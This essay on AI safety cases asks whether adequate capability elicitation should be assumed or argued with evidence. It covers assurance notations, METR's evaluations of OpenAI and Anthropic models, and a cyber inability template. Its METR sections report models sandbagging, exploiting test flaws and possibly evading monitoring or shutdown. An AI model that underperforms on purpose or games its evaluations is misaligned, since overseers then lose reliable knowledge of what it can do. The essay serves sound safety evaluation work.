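# Capability elicitation in AI safety cases: assumption or evidenced subclaim

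## Inability arguments, elicitation and how assurance cases mark what is assumed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases to justify decisions such as building or licensing a system. AI researchers, companies and governments now discuss them as a way to justify releasing an AI model. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a given harm. The evidence for that argument comes from tests, and a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers got the model to show what it can do.

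Elicitation adequacy is the proposition that capability tests brought out what the model can do. A developer writing a safety case can state it as an assumption, argue for it as a claim with its own evidence, or address it in a separate argument about how much confidence the tests deserve. The choice affects what evidence the developer has to gather and what a reviewer can ask for.

### What a safety case contains

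*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The developer usually writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer carries the burden of proof, so readers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

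Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport once assured safety by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not lead developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases grew out of that dissatisfaction. Critics of safety cases argue that they can create false assurance, because a sound case is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

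"Assurance case" is a broader term than "safety case" because it also covers arguments about security, reliability and other properties. Most of the notation described below comes from that broader field.

### The inability argument and its missing premise

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it could not cause a particular harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires that the system be unable to cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, including one where it runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In the paper's version of the argument, a red team, which plays the part of the attacker, lists ways to cause the harm and designs safe "proxy tasks" that a system would have to manage to carry them out. If the system fails the proxy tasks, the developer infers that it could not cause the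 harm either.

They rate inability arguments as potentially strong and already mostly practical, but poor at scaling to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

In an invented example used for the rest of this discussion, a developer wants to claim that a model cannot help a novice find software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit). The testers write 40 short programs, plant one flaw in each and ask the model to find it. They decide beforehand that a model that can find fewer than 20 is too weak to help a novice. The model finds three.

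Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. A model able to help a novice would be able to find at least 20 of the 40 flaws.
2. A model able to find at least 20 would have done so in this test.
3. The model found three.

The second and third premises together imply that the model cannot find 20, and the first then implies that it cannot help a novice. Short versions of the argument tend to mention the tasks and the score but omit the second premise, that elicitation was adequate. Without that premise, the score shows only what the model did on one occasion. The first premise matters just as much, but it concerns the choice of tasks, and a developer could choose excellent tasks and still run them badly.

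In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe their method for building and examining assurance cases. They distinguish a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", which states what the evidence means. For example, "The model found three of 40 flaws in this test" is a measured claim, while "The model cannot find 20" is a useful claim. Inferring the second from the first depends on adequate elicitation.

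### Elicitation and how it falls short

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers can reword the prompt, give the model tools, or let it use more computing power. They can build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task.

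Under-elicitation occurs when a model does worse in a test than it could for the people or in the settings the risk concerns. It usually has ordinary causes. Suppose the testers in the example sent one plain prompt per program and gave the model no means of running code. A novice at home might let the same model run each program, read the error messages and try again twenty times, and might find well over 20 flaws. Clymer and colleagues note that careful prompting sometimes greatly improves a language model's performance, and that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. They therefore ask the developer to show that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the system, which doesn't require finding the best possible method.

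Sandbagging is under-elicitation caused by the model deliberately performing below its ability. Clymer and colleagues raise the possibility that more advanced systems could do this, and add that such a system might even resist fine-tuning. Better prompts and tools are a sensible remedy for ordinary under-elicitation, but a sandbagging model could keep holding back despite them. Evidence that testers worked hard is therefore not enough to show that elicitation was adequate.

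To show that a model has an ability, a developer only has to demonstrate it. But if the model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have elicited it.

A formula shows how much hangs on the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its negation. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

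(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. In the example, *c* is the claim that the model cannot find 20 flaws, and *e* is a score below 20. A model without the ability might score below 20 in 95 tests out of 100. With thorough elicitation, a model with the ability might score below 20 in only five tests out of 100, and the measure is 0.90. With careless elicitation on the same tasks, a model with the ability might score below 20 in 80 tests out of 100, and the measure for the same score drops to about 0.09.

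These figures are made up, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. In their own example, from software testing, a team checks its method of judging test results against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed. The check looks like fairly strong evidence at first, but without more information about the changes, Bloomfield and Rushby put its value at zero.

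### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Authors often draw assurance cases as diagrams, usually in one of two notations. One is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard, a company associated with City University in London. In CAE, a claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis or other record that bears on a claim. An argument, in CAE's narrow sense, is the node that connects a claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it and explains why they are enough to support it.

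CAE also has the side-claim, or side-warrant, which states why an argument step is valid. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example, three subclaims support the claim that the whole test process is sound: the method of judging results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers tested the actual software. The step is valid only if nothing else could make the process unsound, so a side-claim states that there are no other threats to the process.

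A CAE author who writes "assumption" may mean a condition that the case goes on to prove or one that it takes for granted. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evidence for a side-claim, though they mention that people sometimes call it an "assumption". *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies the same method, describes side-claims as offering "additional justification or assumptions".

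Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, doubts that the label "assumption" makes much logical difference. A claim is established only if everything it rests on is true, including any assumptions. Assumptions are special in that other statements may not make sense without them, as the statement that x/y is greater than 3 makes no sense if y is zero. On this view, the argument depends on elicitation adequacy just as much when the developer calls it an assumption, though the label changes whether the developer has to support it.

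### Goal Structuring Notation

The second notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the standard. In Version 3 of its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle. A "solution", drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, describes how lower goals support a higher one. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads show context.

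GSN has a separate symbol for assumptions, an oval marked with the letter A. The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

The first is that an assumption attached to a goal or a strategy applies to the whole argument below that point, so the author need not repeat it. If the developer in the example attaches the oval to a strategy and later adds a second set of tests under the same strategy, the oval covers those tests too, even if different people ran them differently.

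The second rule concerns support. In the core notation, only goals and strategies can have a support line running down from them, so an author cannot hang evidence from an assumption. Nor can the author attach a GSN "justification" to it, since justifications attach only to goals and strategies. Anyone who wants to give reasons for the assumption within the core notation has to redraw it as a goal. (Version 3 also has an extension, assurance claim points, which links parts of a diagram to a separate confidence argument.)

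An undeveloped goal, unlike an assumption, is drawn as an ordinary rectangle with a small hollow diamond at the bottom. SCSC defines it as "a claim which is intentionally left undeveloped in the argument". It has a place for support that has been left empty, whereas an assumption has no such place. The two can seem more alike than they are because both definitions contain the word "intentionally".

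GSN authors can also lose track of a claim by putting it in a strategy, which should only describe the reasoning. SCSC lists this as a common error. For example, the strategy "Argument from failure on well-elicited tests" would contain the claim that elicitation was adequate. Because the diagram presents that claim as neither a goal nor an assumption, nobody has supported it or acknowledged that it is unsupported.

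### Labels that software can read

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a common data format that lets different tools exchange assurance cases. In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.2*, or SACM, every claim carries a label for its status. "Assumed" means that the author declares the claim true and offers no support for it. "NeedsSupport" means that support has yet to come. "Axiomatic" marks a claim that needs no further argument, and "defeated" marks one that contrary evidence or argument has overturned. The default is "asserted". (Version 2.3 followed in October 2023 and a beta of 2.4 in September 2026, according to OMG's *SACM* page.)

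SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* translates a GSN assumption directly into a SACM claim labelled "assumed", an undeveloped goal into one labelled "needsSupport" and an ordinary goal into one labelled "asserted".

A claim with the default label, "asserted", may have a full argument under it, or it may belong to an incomplete case whose author has not yet argued for it. OMG states only that readers can expect support for such a claim, so a reviewer who relies on the label also has to check the structure beneath the claim.

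According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), ISO/IEC 15026, an international standard on systems and software assurance, defines an inference as a reasoning step that derives a claim from a list of subclaims under a specified context. Confidence in the claim then depends on confidence in each subclaim and on a stated justification for the step. The adequacy of elicitation could be one of the subclaims or part of the justification.

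### One example drawn three ways

In the vulnerability example, the top rectangle of each GSN drawing contains the claim "The model cannot help a novice find software vulnerabilities". The strategy below it, "Argument from failure on test tasks", leads to two more claims, each in its own rectangle. Expert reviews of the tasks support the first, that a model able to help a novice would be able to find at least 20 of the 40 flaws. The test report supports the second, that the model found three. The drawings differ only in how they treat the statement "A model able to find at least 20 flaws would have done so in this test".

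To mark the statement as an assumption, the developer puts it in an oval marked A beside the strategy, with a hollow arrow leading to the oval and nothing below it. This notation means that the conclusion holds if the statement is true, and that the developer does not intend to show that it is.

As an **undeveloped claim**, the statement goes in a third rectangle under the strategy, level with the other two, and a solid arrow leads to it. A hollow diamond on the rectangle's lower edge means the developer accepts that the statement needs support but has not supplied any.

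When elicitation is a **supported subclaim**, the rectangle is in the same position but has no diamond, and there are further rectangles beneath it. One might contain the claim that the testers gave the model every tool a novice could easily obtain, with the test configuration as evidence. Another might contain the claim that the score levelled off as the computing budget grew, with the run logs as evidence. A third might address sandbagging. A reviewer can now dispute each claim separately, and can also ask whether the claims are enough together, because the list may have gaps.

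| Treatment of elicitation adequacy | GSN symbol | SACM label | Appearance in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Oval marked A, with nothing below | assumed | Side-claim with nothing below |
| Undeveloped claim | Rectangle with a hollow diamond | needsSupport | Side-claim with nothing below |
| Supported subclaim | Rectangle with claims and evidence below | asserted | Side-claim with claims and evidence below |

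Bloomfield and Rushby require every branch of a finished argument to end in evidence, an assumption, an accepted residual risk or a reference to another completed case. An argument can therefore stop at an assumption but not at an undeveloped claim. Under the review method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an unsupported claim makes every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. A developer who replaces the rectangle and diamond of an undeveloped claim with the oval of an assumption thus turns an unfinished argument into a finished one without running any more tests. The reviewer may still reject the assumption as implausible, since Bloomfield and Rushby also require the finished argument to be sound.

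AI safety cases also use the word "assumption" in another sense, which can cause confusion. Buhl and colleagues list assumptions under scope, as conditions for the case to remain valid. In their example, the case allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, after which the developer must write a new one. That assumption concerns what people will get out of the model later, not whether the original test measured the model properly, which is the question of elicitation adequacy. A developer could allow generously for future gains but add them to a starting score that was far too low.

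CAE diagrams show less of this. Elicitation adequacy would normally be a side-claim next to the argument node, drawn in the same shape as every other claim. CAE has no separate symbol for an assumption, although Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to mark a claim as one. Without that mark, the first two treatments look identical. In a large case that runs over several pages, a reader can also mistake either one for the third, thinking the support is on another page.

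Rushby reproduces a published diagram that has this problem. It comes from a case study of a shutdown system and shows an argument that a test environment is realistic. Several claims in it have nothing beneath them. The reader learns only from the accompanying text that the diagram is a sketch and that its unelaborated subclaims and side-warrants still need evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a partial remedy for unfinished cases. Where a step is incomplete, the software inserts a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaves it without evidence as a reminder of the gap. In the vulnerability example, the side-claim would stay attached to the step from the test score to the model's ability until the developer supplied evidence about elicitation or openly marked adequate elicitation as an assumption.

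## The case for stating elicitation as an explicit assumption

A developer or evaluator who states adequate elicitation as an assumption accepts a weaker conclusion, that the model is too weak to cause the harm if the tests brought out what it can do. Few authors defend this choice in principle. It is made mainly by outside evaluators, who often have to judge a model without knowing everything its developer knows about it. One detailed example is a November 2025 report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of the reasons for the practice apply to developers too.

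### Why nobody can prove that elicitation was adequate

To conclude that the model in the vulnerability example cannot find 20 of the 40 flaws, the developer has to rule out every method a novice might use to get it to find them. One successful prompt or scaffold would refute the conclusion, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because testers can always try another variation and stop only when they run out of time or ideas.

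Failed attempts are some evidence that few methods work. Suppose the testers drew 50 methods at random from all the methods novices would use, and none of them worked. If 6% of novices' methods worked, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. The testers could therefore be roughly 95% confident that the true share is below 6%. But if 1,000 novices each tried one method, a success rate just under 6% would still mean more than 50 successes. Real testers have weaker evidence, because they try the methods they know instead of drawing at random, and the method that works may be one nobody has thought of yet.

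This argument rules out proof, but safety cases do not usually require proof. Engineers cannot test a program on every possible input either, but they still use test results to argue that it is safe enough. Clymer and colleagues' standard of a competitive red team does not require proof either. If lack of proof were enough to justify an assumption, a developer could assume almost every general claim in a safety case, including that the test tasks were well chosen.

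Every argument also relies at some point on a claim that has not been supported. SCSC's GSN standard notes that the claims supporting a conclusion may themselves need support. If the developer claims that the testers gave the model every tool a novice could easily obtain, a reviewer can ask how the testers knew what novices can obtain. If the developer then points to a survey of novices, the reviewer can ask whether the right people answered it. Stating elicitation as an assumption puts the unsupported claim near the top of the argument, where the decision-maker will see it.

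The regress does not determine how many levels down the developer should go before stopping. Two or three levels further down, the developer might be able to assume something much easier to believe, such as that nobody forged the log files. Stopping early makes most sense when the next level would only add another statement that nobody can check.

### What a reader gains from a named assumption

Stating elicitation as an explicit assumption lets readers adjust their confidence in the conclusion. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model cannot help a novice, provided that elicitation was adequate. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that elicitation was adequate can be at least 76% confident in the conclusion (0.95 × 0.80). A more sceptical reader, who puts the chance at 40%, can be at least 38% confident. Both figures are minimums because the model might be unable to help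 a novice even if elicitation was inadequate. If the developer had published only a single figure of 76%, the sceptical reader could not have adjusted it.

Stating the assumption also helps after the decision, because readers know which conclusions to re-examine when someone publishes a much better scaffold a few months later.

By contrast, a claim with thin evidence can look stronger than it is. In GSN, the circle for evidence looks the same whether it refers to 500 pages of run logs or one sentence in an email. A busy reader who finds a circle at the bottom of a branch may think the claim is settled. An assumption's oval is harder to misread this way. The strength of this argument depends on how often reviewers actually make this mistake, which is an empirical question.

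A stated assumption is also more useful when it is specific enough to check. A former employee or a later audit could show that "the developer gave the testers every scaffold its own staff use" is false, whereas "elicitation was adequate" gives them little to check.

### METR's assumptions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Outside evaluators have another reason to make assumptions, because some facts about a model are available only to its developer. METR wanted to know whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or a model that OpenAI might build within the next six months, could cause either of two problems. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of humans and evades shutdown.

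The main measurement was the model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either kind of trouble, and concluded that the risk was low. This is an inability argument, and it would fail if the tests had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

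METR did the work in about two weeks. It received a first version of the model on 4 November and sent OpenAI a "Developer Assurances checklist" the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical parts on 10 November. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. Two days later it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

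The published report contains a summary of OpenAI's answers, set against the assumptions they bear on:

| Key assumption | OpenAI's assertions |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make the results misleading. | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant abilities. It put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. |
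| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or tamper. | The measured abilities fit the trend expected from the growth in training compute. There is no particular reason to think GPT-5's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the evaluators would assume. |
| The evaluators' results are consistent with what OpenAI's researchers know. | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results. It has shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance. |
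| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. It does not let the model carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight. |
| The evaluators' assumptions about future progress are reasonable. | OpenAI shared related confidential information. |

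METR had not verified these assertions independently and chose to "assume they are true for the purposes of this assessment".

The assumption about training matters because OpenAI could have trained the model to fail at dangerous tasks, which would make low scores mean little, or to keep suspicious plans out of its written reasoning, which would do the same for clean-looking transcripts. Evaluators who use a model through an online interface cannot see how its developer trained it. OpenAI ruled out "direct" pressure on the reasoning, which leaves open whether other parts of training had a similar effect indirectly.

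OpenAI's answer about sandbagging gave METR something to compare with its own results. This comparison is more informative than a simple denial, because a model that was holding back would have had to match the performance predicted from its training compute, whether by chance or on purpose. The other half of the answer concerns GPT-5, an earlier model, so it helps only if the new model's reasoning is about as easy to monitor as GPT-5's.

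The assertion about elicitation techniques is the closest to a claim that elicitation was adequate, but its qualifications matter. It covers only techniques that OpenAI knew of, so it would still be true if an outsider discovered another method the following month. It also covers only techniques that "drastically" improve performance. A missing technique would have to multiply the time horizon by more than seven to raise it from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours. Techniques that each added 30% would reach 20 hours only if METR had missed eight of them and their effects multiplied in full. The loose wording therefore matters less here than it would if the model were close to a dangerous level, though whether such a margin can replace evidence about elicitation is a separate question. Sharing a technique with the evaluators also does not guarantee that they had time to use it well.

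Trusting the evidence depends on the assumption about sabotage, because the model might have been able to alter the results if OpenAI had used it to evaluate itself. "Some human oversight" could mean anything from a careful review of each action to an occasional glance.

OpenAI sent METR information about the assumptions on future progress, but the public reader learns nothing else about them. METR used past trends to project a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

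### What METR could test for itself

METR addressed part of the elicitation question itself instead of relying entirely on OpenAI. It allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) per attempt, the largest budget it had used in an evaluation. The model generally used the tokens productively, but the gains were modest beyond 5 million, and METR inferred that a larger budget was unlikely to help. The budget was somewhat less generous than it appears, because a limitation in OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action.

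METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one with "autocompaction", which condenses the record of earlier steps when it grows too long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it had put much less work into the autocompaction scaffold than into its own. So these two obvious alternatives were probably no better, but it is still unclear what a scaffold built for this model could do. Testers can also easily underestimate a model if they rely on one scaffold. If METR had used only Codex, its estimate would have been well under half the one it published.

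METR also checked for cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cases of the model exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. METR staff read those runs, confirmed 14 cases and scored them as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

Some tasks had ambiguous instructions or required tools that the model did not have. Removing seven of these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure favours the model, because the evaluators looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the new model's lead over GPT-5 stayed the same. When METR removed the seven tasks and counted cheating as success, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. The central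 estimate is about a quarter of the 20-hour level, but the top of the interval is fairly close to it.

The evidence on sandbagging was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, some with a monitor and others by hand. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of which human reviewers judged to be false alarms. In earlier work, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging reasoning. METR thought the model could easily recognise a METR test and acknowledged that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance.

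These checks gave METR evidence about budgets, scaffolds and scoring, all of which it could vary. To conclude that elicitation was adequate, METR therefore had to assume only what OpenAI asserted about training and internal techniques, which METR could not see.

### Whether a developer's word counts as evidence

In GSN, nothing can support an assumption, so METR's "key assumptions" are not quite assumptions, because OpenAI's assertions support them. Those assertions are evidence, even if they are weak, because a different answer could have changed the assessment. If OpenAI had said it was withholding a powerful technique, METR could hardly have kept assuming the opposite.

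METR has treated developers' answers as evidence elsewhere. It wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist had made it more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR (2025) listed information about the similarity between model generations among the evidence.

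A more exact diagram of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max case would have a rectangle for the claim that METR received every technique known to improve performance drastically, with a circle below it for OpenAI's answer. An oval beside them would hold the real assumption, that OpenAI answered truthfully and had checked well enough to know.

The strength of the answer as evidence depends on how likely OpenAI would have been to give it if it were false. Suppose OpenAI would give the answer 95 times in 100 if it had shared every such technique. If it had not, it might still give the answer 50 times in 100, perhaps because the employee filling in the checklist had never heard of a colleague's tool. The Kemeny and Oppenheim measure of evidence is then 0.31. If OpenAI would give the false answer only 10 times in 100, the measure rises to 0.81. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer could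 strengthen its answer by making a false one less likely. It could name the people who answered, describe how they searched the company for techniques, and accept a penalty for false statements.

The terms of the evaluation also matter. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was about confidentiality, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers that the pilot was not a formalised oversight relationship. Money is less of a concern, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it model access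 and tokens.

METR's best reason for assuming these statements is that it could not find out whether they were true, a reason that a developer writing its own safety case would not have. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew which techniques they had used and how they had trained the model, so OpenAI could have backed the same statements with records. A developer might still have to assume that nobody outside the company has a better technique, or keep some records confidential, but it would have much less to assume.

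A reviewer who receives only an assumption can call it implausible, but a developer that supplies an argument also gives reviewers reasoning and data to criticise. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report arguing that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had access to additional non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing significant problems with analytical rigour.

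### From the GPT-5 checklist to the 2026 assessments

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published in August 2025, introduced what METR called an "assurance checklist", but the report did not include the full checklist. Lucas Sato, replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, wrote that METR had redacted further details and the checklist's specific language, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. The exact wording of an assumption matters a good deal, as the word "drastically" shows.

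By November 2025, METR (2025) was planning regular assessments of whole companies, based partly on information it would request from them. It ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities and about how the company used and monitored AI internally.

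The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact non-public information about themselves or leave the pilot without public notice before approving the report's release. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Even so, METR (2026) said in its June 2026 progress report that wider analysis and deeper access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR apparently prefers to remove such caveats when it can, which fits the view that an assumption is a fallback for evaluators who lack access.

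Evaluators still relied partly on developers' assertions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire. It also gave outside assessors a guide to setting up its Codex software, so they had practical help with elicitation as well as OpenAI's assurances about it. METR could not obtain a robust time horizon for the model because it cheated so often. METR also worried that future models might look better behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring. It said evaluators cannot check this in a traditional pre-release test because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

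In September 2026, METR published a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

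Conditions of this kind can easily be lost when someone else cites the result. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic judges that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and then states that external testing produced consistent findings. That statement omits METR's qualifications, although METR's summary appears elsewhere in the same document. An assumption helps only readers who see it, and many people read only the executive summary.

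Deeper access does not remove the problem for the public. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Outside readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

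## The case for arguing elicitation as a subclaim with evidence

When a developer argues as a subclaim that its elicitation was adequate, it supports the claim with its own records. These can cover which prompts, tools and scaffolds the testers tried, how much computing power each attempt used, and how the failed attempts went wrong. Reviewers can then examine the records before they accept a low score as a sign that the model lacks the capability.

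### Why elicitation needs evidence of its own

A careful reviewer would require some expert opinion on the tasks in the vulnerability example and a test report for the score. Elicitation matters just as much, so it would be odd to ask for less evidence on it. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to neglect elicitation, because the developer hopes for a low score and careless elicitation lowers it.

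Some evidence about elicitation takes little effort to gather. Even METR, an outside evaluator with about two weeks, could test larger token budgets and other scaffolds.

Presenting elicitation as a claim also makes the developer responsible for answering doubts about it. The reviewer can ask for the run logs, and the developer has to produce evidence or give up the claim. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, writing a side-claim to explain why an argument step works similarly alerts reviewers to a place where doubts could arise.

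### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for developers to adapt. The template was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its conclusion is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the system is too weak to give attackers much help.

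The template uses CAE notation and gives every node a code. C, A and E stand for claim, argument and evidence. D stands for defeater, a stated reason why a claim, its evidence or an inference may fail. The number gives the node's level in the diagram, and an "x" marks a side-claim.

The upper levels narrow cyber risk to particular threats. In the threat Goemans and colleagues work through, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The argument fails if the system raises that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer tests the system on tasks that stand in for real attacks and compares its score with an apprentice's.

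Elicitation enters at level 7. Claim C7.1 is that the system did not score higher than an apprentice on the test, and side-claim C7.x is that there was no under-elicitation. Without C7.x, the test result is weak evidence of what the system can do. Goemans and colleagues argue for C7.x instead of assuming it. In argument A7, they split it into the claims that the testers avoided ordinary, or "prosaic", under-elicitation (C8.1) and that the model was not sandbagging (C8.2).

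This split suits automated tests in which a person can step in to help the model. In an experiment where volunteers use the model to attempt the tasks, adequacy would depend on other things, such as whether the volunteers were as skilled and determined as real attackers.

AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template as a written version of the argument people already make whenever they infer safety from capability tests. According to AISI, feedback on the paper revealed many concrete disagreements. This is some evidence that explicit claims invite challenge, although AISI is describing its own work.

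### Evidence about ordinary under-elicitation

Goemans and colleagues define ordinary under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the threat actor could foreseeably manage. They propose three kinds of evidence that the testers avoided it.

E8.1 covers records of the testing. The developer gives independent reviewers a report on how it elicited the model's abilities, along with transcripts of individual runs. Less direct evidence includes compliance with outside guidelines, such as METR's, and audits of the company's quality management, for example under the international standard ISO 42001.

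These records differ greatly in value as evidence. A reviewer can tell from a transcript whether the model failed because it misunderstood the program or because its debugging tool crashed. An audit certificate shows that the developer has sound procedures, but a developer with sound procedures can still test a particular model badly. Since the developer would probably hold the certificate whether or not it had tested this model well, the certificate scores close to zero on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure of evidence.

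E8.2 is the result of watching what other people achieve. Testers follow code repositories, new papers, and public leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-bench for software engineering and Cybench for cybersecurity. If someone publishes a much better scaffold, the testers should find out and try it. The corresponding defeater, D8.1, is that some people don't publish their improvements.

How much D8.1 matters depends on the attacker. Leaderboards are fairly good evidence about the tools available to amateurs, such as a disgruntled data analyst, who will mostly use what anyone can download. Testers who follow the leaderboards will know about most of those tools. Leaderboards are poor evidence about states, because an intelligence agency can build its own tools and has strong reasons to hide them.

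E8.3 is the result of retesting the model after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. If the model still fails, a lack of suitable prompts is a less likely explanation. But a state might have a private database of vulnerabilities and use it to train the model on better examples than the testers have (defeater D8.2).

Goemans and colleagues also use the label D8.2 for a different problem, which is that the examples may not suit the model or the model may not generalise from them. Testers can commission more varied examples to address this, but they cannot obtain private data such as a foreign agency's database. For both D8.1 and the private-data problem, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively, which limits the damage from poor elicitation but does not show that elicitation was good.

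### Matching the effort to the attacker

On this definition, whether elicitation is adequate depends on the threat actor. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for unsophisticated attackers and ask for more as attackers become more capable. The highest level is state-of-the-art elicitation, which uses the best known methods of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. The attackers they describe range from a technical non-expert with up to $1,000 and several weeks to a state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation over several years.

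Matching even the smallest of these budgets takes care. Suppose the testers in the vulnerability example spend $1,000 running the model across all 40 programs, or $25 per program. A real novice could spend the full $1,000 on one target, so to match the novice, the testers would need to allow up to $1,000 for each program, or $40,000 in all. They would also have to include free tools that cost other people far more than $1,000 to build, because a good scaffold, once published, improves the chances of every novice who finds it.

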